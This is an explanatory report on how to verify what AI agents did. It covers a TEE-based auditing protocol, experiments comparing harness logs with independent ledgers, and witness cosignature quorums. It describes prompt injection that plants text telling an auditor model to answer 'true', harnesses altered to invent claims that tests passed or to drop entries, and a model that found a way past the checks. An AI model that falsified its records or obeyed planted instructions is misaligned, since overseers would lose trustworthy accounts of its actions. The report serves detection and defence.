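A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it runs. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, uses one to let an outsider ask questions about private data without seeing it. The protocol has three roles. The prover owns the data, the verifier asks the questions, and an auditor, a language model agent in the TEE, reads the data and answers. Rowstron tested the protocol on source code but expects it to work for other kinds of data. For the March emails, the firm would be the prover and the customer the verifier. An audit would go as follows:

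1. The firm signs a ticket with a random session number, the time, its public key and two limits. The limits might be 40 questions for the session and 50 requests to the firm's data server for each question.
2. The firm starts the auditor in the TEE, and the auditor creates a new key pair. The hardware signs a statement, called a quote, that covers a hash of the auditor's code, its public key and the ticket.
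3. The firm hashes all its files and sends the auditor a signed list of the hashes.
4. The customer checks the quote to make sure that the expected code is running, then sends a question.
5. The auditor lists, searches and reads files through the firm's server. If a file doesn't match its hash on the list, the auditor stops the audit.
6. The auditor answers true, false, unsure or error. A fixed filter blocks any other output.
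7. The firm countersigns the answer. The auditor then signs the firm's signature together with the question, and this becomes the customer's certificate.

At the end, the auditor also writes a full report with its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the firm can open it. The firm could use the report in court to show how the auditor reached its answers.

The certificate gets its connection to the files from a hash chain:

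H₀ = H(hash of the file list ‖ ticket)

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the auditor's request, such as to read a file, and aᵢ is the firm's reply. When the firm countersigns, it signs the latest value of the chain, the answer, the question count and a token that contains the quote. The firm therefore cannot later deny which files it showed or which auditor code read them. Rowstron says the chain also binds the auditor's reasoning, but the formula covers only requests and replies.

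The file list dates from the start of the audit, so the firm could have edited its March logs the day before or left the gateway's log out of the list. If log witnesses had cosigned the logs in March, the auditor could check for edits by comparing the files with the old roots.

### What Rowstron proved and tested

Rowstron checked the protocol formally with two tools. He used TLA+, a language for modelling systems and checking every state they can reach, to model a prover that shows conflicting versions of a file, replays old signatures and tries to forge certificates. In this model, the customer accepts an answer only if the chain covers everything the auditor read, including any malicious text. Rowstron also used Tamarin, a tool for analysing cryptographic protocols, to prove that a network attacker cannot obtain the private files, impersonate the auditor or alter the chain, and that the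 prover cannot disown what it signed.

Neither result shows that the auditor's answers are correct. The firm could use prompt injection, planting a sentence in a file that tells the language model to answer "true". Rowstron accepts that the auditor cannot avoid reading such text, but the firm has to plant it before the audit and then sign for it, so the attempt leaves evidence. Rowstron thinks the audit would probably catch a cheating firm, but the experiments did not test this. The firm also keeps the files, so an investigator might have to force it to produce them. The customer could ask whether any file contains planted instructions, but the same auditor would give the answer.

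The limit on questions protects the firm's data. Each answer has four possible values, or two bits, so 40 answers reveal at most 80 bits. That is too few to extract a 256-bit key in one session, but enough for a short secret. Thirty true-or-false questions, for example, are enough to find a credit card number from a known issuer. Rowstron suggests the prover could approve each question in advance, which should prevent such a search. The budget may need to be larger in practice, since seven of the 21 main test audits used more than 40 questions.

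Those audits covered the published code of 21 computer science papers. A verifier agent broke five broad questions, such as whether the code implemented what the paper described, into simpler ones for the auditor. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and involved 204 to 1,046 requests for data. The language model accounted for at least 96% of the time.

The test computer had no suitable TEE, so Rowstron emulated both the TEE and its quotes. The experiments therefore provide much evidence about speed and answer quality, but little about the hardware protection. The auditor used a remote model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which meant sending material to Google's service. The protocol has a more private mode that runs a smaller model inside the TEE, but these experiments did not use it.

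When given the correct paper, the verifier agent reported that 18 of the 21 codebases implemented it, two did so partly and one did not. It found good evidence for the published results in 19. Rowstron inspected the five unexpected answers and judged them correct. When given a randomly chosen wrong paper instead, the verifier answered no to both questions for all 21 codebases.

An unrelated paper is an easy case, however. The auditor passed a harder test when Rowstron ran it on an early draft of *Agentic Witnessing* itself. The draft described limits on the number of questions, but the code did not yet have those limits, and the auditor reported them missing.

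The other three questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. These did not depend on the paper, so the answers should have been the same in both rounds, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20%, which is right only if the total includes the first two questions. On the cryptography question, 8 of 21 answers changed.

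Rowstron also compared the auditor's answers with those of Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the code. They disagreed on 11 answers, all to the last three questions. In one case, the auditor accepted a codebase as complete, but Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons. A certificate for that answer would still have had valid signatures. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a certificate can't be more reliable than the model that produced the answer.

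Checking the March claim may not require a language model. A short conventional program in the TEE could compare the two logs to find out whether every email in the gateway's log has a matching grant. It would give the same answer every time, and planted sentences would not affect it. A model is more useful for questions of judgement, such as whether the agent's summary was faithful to the documents.

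### What each signer can see

| Signer | Holder of the key | Can see | Cannot see | Who else learns the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called service | The service's operator | Calls that reach it, and its own replies | Calls to other services, and the agent's reasons | The owner, from its own copy of the call |
| Operator's gateway | The agent's operator | Traffic routed through it, including the content if it can decrypt it | Traffic on other routes, and what a service does after replying | Nobody |
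| Outsider's gateway | The outsider | The same as the operator's gateway | The same as the operator's gateway | The outsider |
| Countersigning service | The outsider | The claim that the agent submits | The action itself | The outsider, as far as the claim describes it |
| Auditor in a TEE | The auditor program | The files that the operator supplies | The original events, missing files and earlier edits | The model's provider, if the model is remote; the verifier gets only short answers |

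For tx-19, the mail provider is the best placed of these signers because it is independent of the firm, it handled the email, and signing would reveal little to anyone else. For tx-23, the provider's receipt would show that the email went to the press address, but not what the user had agreed to. The user confirmed that email in a chat window, and the mail provider never received the confirmation. A gateway would see the confirmation only if it also carried the traffic between the agent and its language model. If an outside company hosts the model, that company normally receives the chat text too, and it could keep its own ledger of what it received and returned.

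## How much does an independent record catch that the operator's log misses?

A model provider's ledger would be a second account of the run, separate from the harness's own. To measure what such an account adds, Dai and colleagues ran coding agents in a sandbox that kept its own ledger of each run, falsified some of the harnesses' records, and counted how often readers and automatic checks detected the false records.

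Their main experiment used five open-source harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. Each did fourteen programming tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. Eight tasks recreate faults from real production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 in these runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in later sets.

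### What harnesses leave behind

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding, to see whether each kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. None had one. Three had part of it, an append-only audit log, but a reader must trust the framework to have written the log correctly.

Results were similar on a finer, five-level scale. Fourteen frameworks were on the lowest level because they either keep no lasting record of a session or rewrite and delete it in normal use. The other two, aider and deepseek-harness, keep an append-only record that only the harness writes. To reach the next level, a framework would need a second writer, outside the harness.

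Language models scored the frameworks and had to quote the code behind each score. A model from another company rescored every framework and also found no complete case. People checked part of the audit, but they looked at other properties, so the finding of no complete cases depends on the models' reading of the code. The audit also leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly found that agent logging relies mainly on instruments inside the agent's own software, although some systems also record at boundaries outside it.

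A hash chain would not have made these records much more credible. Dai and colleagues added code to aider that made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, the code left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model never wrote, in which the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain over aider's record verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider wrote. These runs illustrate in practice the proof that integrity does not establish completeness.

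Records can also lose entries when nobody has tampered with the harness. In 28 runs of unmodified SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved record. The losses affected 19 runs. In 21 cases the model had requested several calls at once, which SWE-agent does not allow. SWE-agent prompted the model to try again and saved neither the request nor the refusal. Another 14 calls contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two losses remain unexplained.

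SWE-agent refused at least 35 of these calls, so their absence hides attempts rather than completed actions. Those attempts could matter a great deal to an investigator who wants to know whether an agent tried to do something forbidden. Of 365 unaltered records from the main sets of runs, 33 had missing or mislabelled entries that could mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

### What readers notice

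An auditor without a second record can only read the first one carefully. To see how well that works, Dai and colleagues gave the records to three language models. Each model also received the output of the failing test before the run and a list of the final code changes, both in files written by the benchmark.

The readers had to name the fault that the agent was working on. In a separate exercise, they had to say whether someone had altered a record. For this exercise, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change in each copy. They removed an entry from 46, rewrote an entry in 28 (turning a failed test into a passed one, for example) and added an invented entry to 41. No reader saw the edited and clean copies of a record side by side.

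| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged edited copies | Flagged clean copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| Human annotators, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 36.5% | 9.6% |

The record clearly helps with diagnosis. Claude named the fault in 17% of runs when it had only the final code. But the two readers best at naming the fault missed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught more mainly because it flagged all records more often, whether or not they had been altered. If one record in ten were altered, about half of Claude's flags and four-fifths of Gemini's would be on unaltered records.

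Missing entries were especially hard to notice. Claude caught 66% of the invented entries but 39% of the missing ones, and DeepSeek caught 80% of the invented entries but 22% of the missing ones.

The readers also overrated their evidence. They had to quote passages to support their answers and say whether each passage was more than the agent's own word. Gemini said 96% of its quotations were, but only 41% qualified under the researchers' rules. Claude said 87% of its quotations were, and 69% qualified. Only 16 to 22% of the three models' quotations came from material the harness had not written, all of it in the benchmark's two files, which an ordinary run record would not include.

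The readers' instructions may be part of the problem. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a much smaller model on runs of a simulated support desk. When told to check every step, the model flagged every fault of four types and none of 100 clean runs. But those faults were the agent's own mistakes, and they were visible in the record.

Dai and colleagues found that asking readers directly whether a record was faithful helped them catch inventions but not omissions. They put this question to two of their readers about the falsified aider records. Claude rejected all 14 records with the invented paragraph. It also rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but that rate is little higher than its rate for honest records, 5 of 13. DeepSeek rejected 11 of 14 honest records. Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect reader can't detect an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

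### Comparing two records in both directions

A harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues record at those two points. All traffic between the harness and the model passes through a proxy that logs each request and reply. The sandbox where the harness acts logs which processes start and which files change. Another program copies the harness's own record as it is written, so a later edit is easy to find. All of these records go into one hash-chained ledger, and a public service timestamps its latest hash.

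The comparison works on units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output sent back to the model. Two automatic checks match the units word for word:

- **The query** takes each unit in the ledger and looks for it in the harness's record. If it isn't there, the harness left it out.
- **The reverse check** takes each unit in the harness's record and looks for it in the ledger. If it isn't there, the harness invented or rewrote it.

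The query can find calls that SWE-agent omits from its saved record. When the model asks to read two files in one reply, the proxy logs the arguments of both calls, but SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks the model again and saves only the new reply. The query searches the saved record for the arguments of the rejected calls, finds no match and reports them as missing. The reverse check reports nothing, because everything SWE-agent saved also passed through the proxy.

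In the opposite case, the ledger ends with the model's final reply, but aider's record follows that reply with the invented paragraph about passing tests. The reverse check reports the paragraph because it isn't in the ledger. The query reports nothing, because aider's record contains every unit in the ledger.

Zhao recommends the same two-way comparison between an agent's log and a mail gateway's. A ledger of model traffic could also help explain the fourth March email, which the gateway recorded but the agent's log did not. If the model had generated a request to send it, the ledger would contain that request, and the query would list it as missing from the agent's log. If a complete ledger contained no such request, a person or a program acting without the model probably sent the email.

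Each harness stores its record in a different format, so the reverse check needs 15 to 26 lines of code per format to split the record into units. It also needs exemptions for text that a harness legitimately records but never sends to the model. The most common case is the last tool output of a run, because the run ends before the harness sends that output.

The rest of the mechanism takes about 230 lines of code. The proxy delays each model call by about a millisecond. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the harness's record, although the test version stored 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

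### How the checks performed

Dai and colleagues tested the checks under increasingly realistic conditions:

| Test | Conditions | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write false records | The researchers knew the format and what was false | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Edited copies from the main runs | The checks could compare each copy with its clean original | 98 of 115 | Not comparable |
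| Edited copies from the DeepSeek runs | The checks read one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 or 1 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| Edited copies from the GPT-5.5 runs | The researchers fixed all rules and exemptions before the first run | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

In the aider test, the query found all 14 missing replies and the reverse check found all 14 invented paragraphs. The hash chain accepted all 28 of these records.

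The result of 98 out of 115 overstates how well the checks work in one respect, because the researchers developed the rules using these same records and a real auditor has no clean original for comparison. However, 15 of the 17 misses were in SWE-agent's format, which did not yet have a rule for the reverse check.

The DeepSeek runs come closer to an actual audit. The checks found 43 of 44 omissions, 28 of 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 inventions. The number of false alarms is less certain. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of 115 clean records, or 32%. After reading some of the records, they added exemptions that reduced the number to one. The new exemptions are not arbitrary, because they depend on an entry's place in the record and not on its wording. But anyone can remove false alarms they have already seen, so the lower figure is little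 evidence of how the check would do on new records.

The GPT-5.5 runs answer that objection. The researchers committed the rules and exemptions to their repository before the first run, then tested three of the harnesses. The checks found 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The query correctly flagged 15 of those 84, all from SWE-agent, because they had lost tool calls.

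Zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, and that limit could be higher because the runs share only fourteen tasks. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different runs, the reverse check flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too loose to find anything.

They later added cline and opencode under the same rules. The reverse check flagged none of 56 clean records, and the two checks together found 52 of 56 alterations. That total includes all eight of opencode's omissions. The scoring script chosen in advance credited only three of them, for a total of 47, because it could not read opencode's exported database properly. In a further test, a model that knew the rules found one way past the checks, which a small repair closed.

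These results depend on the harness being unable to bypass the proxy or write to the ledger. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a recorder attached to an agent in any of several ways captures only the calls that reach it. In the main runs, nothing prevented a harness from bypassing the proxy. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers made the proxy the only way out of the network and gave the harness no access to the ledger's side of the database. No connection outside the proxy succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

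### When the harness also misleads the model

If a harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in its own record, that information enters the ledger too. The two accounts then agree, so comparing them does not expose the falsehood.

Dai and colleagues tested this on 14 runs of mini-SWE-agent. They added code that replaced the output of a failed test with a passing result before the model or the record received it. The replacement took effect in 11 runs. The environment side of the ledger had recorded each test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. Comparing these codes with the record exposed all 11 false results and raised no alarm on 14 ordinary runs.

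In two of the 14 runs, the agent had not fixed the fault. When Claude read only the harness's record, it correctly said so both times. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly said that both faults were fixed. Two runs are very few, but Claude may have mistaken the ledger's repetition of the false test result for independent confirmation. A verifier therefore needs to know where the text in a ledger came from as well as who recorded it.

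The same problem affects tx-23, the email to the press that the user confirmed in a chat window. The model provider would have a copy of the confirmation, but only as text that the firm's harness sent. A harness could invent the user's words, and the provider would record them in the same way. The reverse check does not examine these prompts because nothing independent records what the user typed. Good evidence of the user's consent would have to come from the user's side, for example from a separate approval page.

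Recording at the environment boundary has its own gaps. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines commands that change between the harness and the program that runs them, for instance when a wrapper interprets them differently. A run record normally has only the text the agent sent and the result it got back. The harness and the ledger's model side could therefore contain the same command even though the computer never executed it in that form. The paper's remedy is to replace the target program with one that reports what it received and executes nothing.

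Other systems watch the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files and devices. *AgentSight* (2025) observes both model traffic and kernel events from outside the agent. Dai and colleagues call it the closest earlier system to theirs and say their main addition is the comparison with the harness's record. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows processes and files, so if an agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later, the monitor links the two. In one controlled scenario, it reconstructed a chain of events that was missing from the application's own trace, which shows that such gaps can occur but not how common they are. The monitor slowed the tested workloads by 0.2 to 3.5%.

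Kernel events could cover some of what Dai and colleagues' two main checks miss. Their ledger lists the processes that ran, but the query does not compare that list with the harness's record, because the record has no matching entries. If a script started by the agent launched another program, the launch would be in the ledger, but neither check would flag it, so somebody would have to read the list to find it.

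### The model provider's copy

In these experiments the operator runs the proxy and the ledger, so a dishonest operator could rewrite the ledger to match a false record. But when an outside company hosts the model, that company may have its own copy of each call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, within 24 hours of the calls. Every copy matched the ledger's byte for byte, and the two checks produced the same findings from either source.

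The provider's copies matched the operator's ledger, which shows that they are complete enough to replace the ledger's record of model calls. Nobody had rewritten the ledger, so the match does not show whether the copies would expose a dishonest operator. For the later cline and opencode runs, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those also matched, but the other 158 calls (27%) had no outside evidence.

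Such copies also don't last long. OpenAI's developer documentation says logs for monitoring abuse normally last up to 30 days, and its Responses API stores replies for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes what its API customers send and receive within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal requirements. If a client complained on 20 March about the email of 6 March, the provider might still have its copy of the call, but it probably wouldn't by the time a lawsuit began in May.

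Some customers arrange for the provider to keep nothing. Under its Zero Data Retention option, OpenAI ignores any request to store a reply. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) extends this option to the company's most capable models, with a new safety system that leaves the content on infrastructure the customer controls. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its own retention rule after business customers objected. A firm whose agent handles confidential client documents has good reason to choose zero retention, but it would then lose the best outside evidence of what its agent did.

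A provider could avoid this conflict by signing a salted hash of each request and reply, returning the signature and salt to the customer, and deleting the content. The customer would keep the text and salt, and a verifier could check them against the signature years later.

Signatures would also show whether an operator had edited the provider's copies after downloading them. Without them, a customer or court would need to get the copies directly from the provider. Either way, the copies would not show calls that the operator sent to a different provider or to a model on its own machines.

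### How far the results apply

The experiments cover only short programming tasks, and most of the records tested contain a single false entry. An agent that runs for days, browses websites and works with other agents would produce many more kinds of entry. Each new format needs a rule, and a software update could change a format without warning. The false-alarm rate might therefore be higher in practice than in the tests.

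The ledger also has known gaps. It does not treat text shorter than 20 characters as a unit, and a command to delete a folder can be shorter than that. The environment side would still record the process, though. The last tool output of a run never returns to the model, so the ledger has only the exit code of the program that produced it. One of the two misses in the GPT-5.5 test was a rewrite of such an output.

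No other team appears to have repeated the experiments, and no published result contradicts them. Dai and colleagues wrote down 59 predictions before their later experiments. Of these, 45 held as stated, and they list the failures. They also released their data and code, so others can check the counts.

The tests' most important assumption is that the operator is honest. They measure how well a ledger exposes a faulty or dishonest harness, which is useful to a firm that runs someone else's harness. If a customer had a dispute with the firm itself, the firm would control both the agent's log and the ledger. Dai and colleagues say that without the provider's copy, the ledger is only "a consistency check under the operator's control".

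They did not test cosigning. Log witnesses could stop the operator from rewriting the ledger unnoticed after a dispute began, but not from setting the proxy to omit some calls from the start.

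## What must be trusted for a cosignature to mean anything?

If outside witnesses cosigned the log of Zhao's firm, a customer would no longer have to trust the firm not to rewrite it. The customer would instead rely on these assumptions:

- The firm's software recorded the run honestly before the witnesses signed.
- Enough witnesses are independent of the firm and of one another.
- Nobody else can use the witnesses' keys.
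- The witnesses' clocks are roughly right.
- The customer has the right keys and the right quorum rule.
- Enough witnesses stay online.

### Honest capture

If the harness writes the wrong recipient for email tx-19, or leaves the email out, the witnesses will still cosign the record. An Internet-Draft posted to the IETF (2026) even treats log entries as "opaque" strings of bytes. Adding witnesses therefore does not reduce this risk.

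A second recorder does reduce it, as the experiments with ledgers and provider copies showed. Maintainer adds a safeguard for the time between submitting an entry and sealing it. The registry that keeps the log should return a signed receipt as soon as it accepts an event. If the event never appears under a later checkpoint, the receipt holder can publish the receipt as evidence of the omission. This helps most when an outsider submits the event. A mail provider that sent its delivery notices straight to the log could notice a missing one, but a firm hiding an email would have no reason to report that its own entry was missing.

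### How many dishonest witnesses a quorum can tolerate

An honest witness never cosigns two conflicting versions of the same log. Suppose a log has n witnesses, b of which are dishonest and will sign anything the operator sends, and the verifier requires k cosignatures.

To create a split view, the operator needs k cosignatures on the customer's version and another k on the auditor's. That makes 2k cosignatures from only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both versions. Only dishonest witnesses will do that. A split view is therefore impossible if

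b < 2k − n

The operator can succeed if b is 2k − n or more. The dishonest witnesses sign both versions of the log, and the operator splits the honest witnesses into two groups and shows each group a different version from the start.

With ten witnesses, the choice of k has these effects:

| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Absent witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A split view is possible even with none | 5 |
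| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

Requiring cosignatures from five of the ten witnesses allows a split view even if everyone is honest, because five can sign one version and the other five can sign the other. Each further cosignature required lets the verifier tolerate two more dishonest witnesses but one fewer absence. Requiring seven sets both limits at three. This follows a rule that Syta and colleagues take from research on distributed agreement, which says that a verifier should require 2F + 1 cosignatures when at most F of 3F + 1 witnesses are faulty.

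Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign, which leaves less room for honest witnesses to be offline. If three of ten witnesses refuse and one honest witness is offline, only six can sign, and the log cannot get the seven cosignatures it needs.

A verifier with a more modest aim needs fewer cosignatures. If at most three witnesses are dishonest, four cosignatures guarantee that at least one honest witness has seen the checkpoint, but they don't prevent a split view. Syta and colleagues use this lower threshold in their threat model for stolen keys, where the aim is to expose the thief.

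Customers and monitors can also use different thresholds. If customers require c cosignatures and monitors require m, the two sets share at least c + m − n witnesses, and that number must be larger than b. Valsorda gives the example of customers requiring three out of ten and monitors requiring at least eight. The guaranteed overlap is one witness, so this rule fails if one is dishonest. If customers required five and monitors nine, the overlap would be at least four, so the rule would tolerate three dishonest witnesses.

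Valsorda's keyserver requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses: Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys. By the formula, it tolerates no dishonest witness. But Geomys is Valsorda's organisation and also runs the keyserver's log. If Geomys wanted to cheat, its witness could sign two versions of the log while TrustFabric signed one and Mullvad signed the other. Both versions would then have two cosignatures, even though TrustFabric and Mullvad had behaved honestly.

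A monitor could close this gap by requiring all three cosignatures, since any version a user accepts must carry at least one from an outside witness. The keyserver is a demonstration, so the choice does little harm there. A customer of Zhao's firm should not count a cosignature from a witness that the firm runs.

### Why witnesses need to fail separately

The formula gives the number of dishonest witnesses a quorum can tolerate, but not how likely that number is. Suppose each of ten witnesses has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control at some point. These are illustrative figures, since nobody has published real rates. If the risks are independent, the probability that four or more are compromised is

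P = Σ C(10, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i = 4 to 10

which is about 0.1%. If all ten run on one host and that host has a 5% chance of compromise, the probability is 5%, about fifty times higher.

Spreading the witnesses over more hosts doesn't always help. With five witnesses on each of two hosts, an attacker has to compromise only one host, and the probability of a successful attack rises to almost 10%. With four hosts and no more than three witnesses on each, the attacker has to compromise two, and the probability falls to about 1.4%. A verifier who wants to tolerate three dishonest witnesses should therefore not rely on more than three that share a host. The same limit makes sense for witnesses that share an owner, software or a chip maker.

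Witnesses run by different companies may still not be independent. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first policy that Sigsum published for production use, which lists two logs and three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis each run one of the witnesses, but they have the same parent company, so one decision by the parent could affect all three. Rudberg calls the shared ownership a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses.

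The ArmoredWitness network uses small dedicated devices with open-source hardware and software. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians have installed 15 of them around the world. However, a single Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and Transparency.dev counts it as a single "reputational unit". A thief would have to reach several custodians, but a malicious software update might reach every device. The devices' public firmware log would at least leave evidence of such an update. A customer who accepted cosignatures from seven of these devices would still depend heavily on TrustFabric.

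Two witnesses from unrelated firms may rent machines from the same cloud provider or run the same software, which a list of company names doesn't reveal. A single bug in shared software can affect several operators. In the release notes for one of its packages, Sigsum told all users to upgrade a shared set of witness tools because two of the tools had bugs.

### Who chooses and pays the witnesses

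In the design by Syta and colleagues, the authority that signs the statements also chooses the witnesses and publishes the list. This works well against someone who steals the authority's key, because the authority wants honest witnesses to expose the thief. In a dispute over what an agent did, the operator itself may want to deceive, and could choose witnesses that will help.

An operator can run all the witnesses itself. Coproduct's *Split-Trust* is a guide to running a quorum of one's own witnesses in different regions, "with zero external parties". This protects the operator against an intruder who takes over one region or steals one key. But a customer in a dispute with that operator has to treat every witness as potentially dishonest, so no threshold k of the n witnesses can help. The customer also couldn't tell from the cosignatures themselves that the operator ran the witnesses, because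 they would look exactly like those of outsiders.

The customer should therefore choose the witnesses, or agree on them with the firm before the run. Their contract could list each witness, its owner and its host, and include a procedure for replacing any witness that closes.

Most public witnesses are free. They are cheap to run because they store little and check only short proofs. In *Certificate Transparency*, IPng Networks offers its witnesses as a "courtesy", without guaranteed service. According to Transparency.dev, TrustFabric invites anyone who wants a service agreement to contact it.

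A witness paid by the operator has a financial reason to keep that operator as a client, as financial auditors do. But a log witness has less room to be lenient than an auditor, who has to make judgements. A witness that cosigns two conflicting checkpoints creates proof of its own misconduct, although the risk of exposure deters it only if someone is likely to obtain both checkpoints. Unpaid witnesses avoid this conflict of interest but have little obligation to continue. Customers and operators could share the fee, or a common fund could pay witnesses a fixed amount that does not depend on any one operator.

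### Safe keys and a reliable memory

Anyone who steals a witness's key can cosign any version of a log with any date. Such theft is hard to notice. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that anyone can compare a log's signed promises with its current contents, but witnesses keep no history of the checkpoints they signed. Syta and colleagues recommend that witnesses publish everything they cosign. A witness could then find cosignatures that are missing from its list.

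Operators protect their keys in different ways. ArmoredWitness uses its own hardware. Sigsum provides scripts for keeping keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign data without releasing the key, and its release notes link the scripts to Glasklar Teknik's log and witness keys. According to Geomys's *The Navigli Staging Witness*, the Geomys witness uses software keys on an encrypted disk that staff unlock when the machine starts. The witness also shares that machine with Geomys's production certificate logs. A security module makes a key harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the witness's computer may still be able to send the module false checkpoints to sign.

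A witness must also remember the last checkpoint it signed. If it loses its stored data, it is like a new witness, which may take its first checkpoint on trust (software package *Witness*, 2025). It could then cosign a rewritten log. The quorum formula counts such a witness as dishonest, even if nobody there intended harm.

TrustFabric warns that it may reset its development witness or change the witness's keys without notice, and that nobody should rely on it. The keyserver's policy, which requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, includes this one. A policy for real disputes should use witnesses whose operators promise to preserve both their keys and their stored checkpoints.

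### Moving trust to a chip maker

Sealed hardware could let a verifier trust a witness without trusting the people who run it. *Hardening Witnesses* describes a prototype on Google Cloud that works as follows:

1. An AMD processor isolates the witness software from the rest of the cloud machine and supports a signed statement about which software is running.
2. Google's key service generates and stores the witness's key, and lets only software with an approved hash use it.
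3. An automated job at GitHub publishes Google's audit logs and the access settings.
4. Anyone can trace the approved hash to public source code, and check that the code signs only consistent checkpoints and that the settings admit no other user of the key.

The operator then has no copy of the key and cannot secretly replace the software. But the verifier has to trust AMD's isolation, Google's key service and GitHub's automated jobs. The article acknowledges this, but argues that AMD and Google probably deserve more trust than the people who run a witness. That argument is good when the operator is an unknown volunteer, but weaker when the customer's main worry is pressure on Google. The witness also keeps its last checkpoint in Google's storage, outside the sealed machine. Anyone who could replace that checkpoint with an older one might get the witness to sign a rewritten log.

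*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation alone cannot guarantee that such hardware is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology, describes a record of vulnerabilities that "grows every year". Rowstron's sealed auditor also depends on such hardware.

The risk is greater when many witnesses use the same design, because a single flaw could expose all of them. Ten sealed witnesses with chips from one maker are therefore closer to the shared-host example than to the one with independent risks. A mixed group would be safer, with some witnesses in sealed cloud machines and others on dedicated devices or in security modules.

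Cloud witnesses could increase the number of operators, which is a good reason to accept some of this risk. Adit, in *Confidential computing*, describes a witness network that relies mainly on custom hardware and needs something easier to deploy in order to grow. More operators would help with independence, provided they do not all choose the same cloud.

### Sound clocks

A witness's slow clock can make an entry look older than it is. If the firm adds a false entry on 20 March and the witness's clock is 16 days behind, the cosignature will be dated 4 March. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* lets verifiers reject a time in the future, but that doesn't help when the clock is slow.

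With several cosignatures, the verifier can find a safer date. Suppose the checkpoint has seven cosignatures and at most three of the witnesses' clocks are wrong. The verifier sorts the times and takes the fourth earliest. At least one of the four earliest times must come from a correct clock, so the entry existed by the fourth time. If three witnesses give 4 March and four give 20 March, the verifier can conclude only that the entry existed by 20 March.

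A monitor checking whether a checkpoint is recent can use the fourth latest time for the same reason. With seven cosignatures, the fourth earliest and fourth latest times are both the median. With more or fewer, they differ, and the verifier has to choose the one that fits the question.

This method fails if too many witnesses get their time from the same faulty source. Syta and colleagues warn that an attacker can impersonate a time service, and suggest that witnesses refuse to cosign statements whose timestamps differ from their own clocks by minutes or hours. This check protects against a wrong time from the log, and witnesses could protect against errors in their own clocks by using several time services.

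### The right keys and the right quorum rule

A customer who gets the policy from someone other than the firm can still have practical problems. Rudberg notes that copying a policy from a software release page is cumbersome and that users may end up with the wrong one. Sigsum's tools now include built-in policies with names such as "sigsum-generic-2025-1". Sigsum's rule is that a named policy does not change after release, and that a policy with new witnesses gets a new name.

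This makes mistakes less likely, but the customer now trusts whoever distributed the tools. A policy file with the same name on the customer's computer also takes priority over the built-in one, so someone who could write to the right folder could replace the list of witnesses.

Policies also have to change when witnesses replace their keys, which IPng Networks' witnesses do every year. Under Maintainer's draft, both the old and new keys should sign each replacement, and the log should record it. If the new key's signature alone were enough, anyone who could edit the directory of witnesses could insert their own key.

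A genuine proof can fail verification after its witness shuts down. In *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, mchack-work imagines a customer who buys a hardware device whose proof depends on a witness that has since shut down. The proof fails because the maker has removed that witness from its current policy. Agent records could have the same problem, since a lawsuit over an agent's email could easily still be running after the witness that cosigned the record has shut down.

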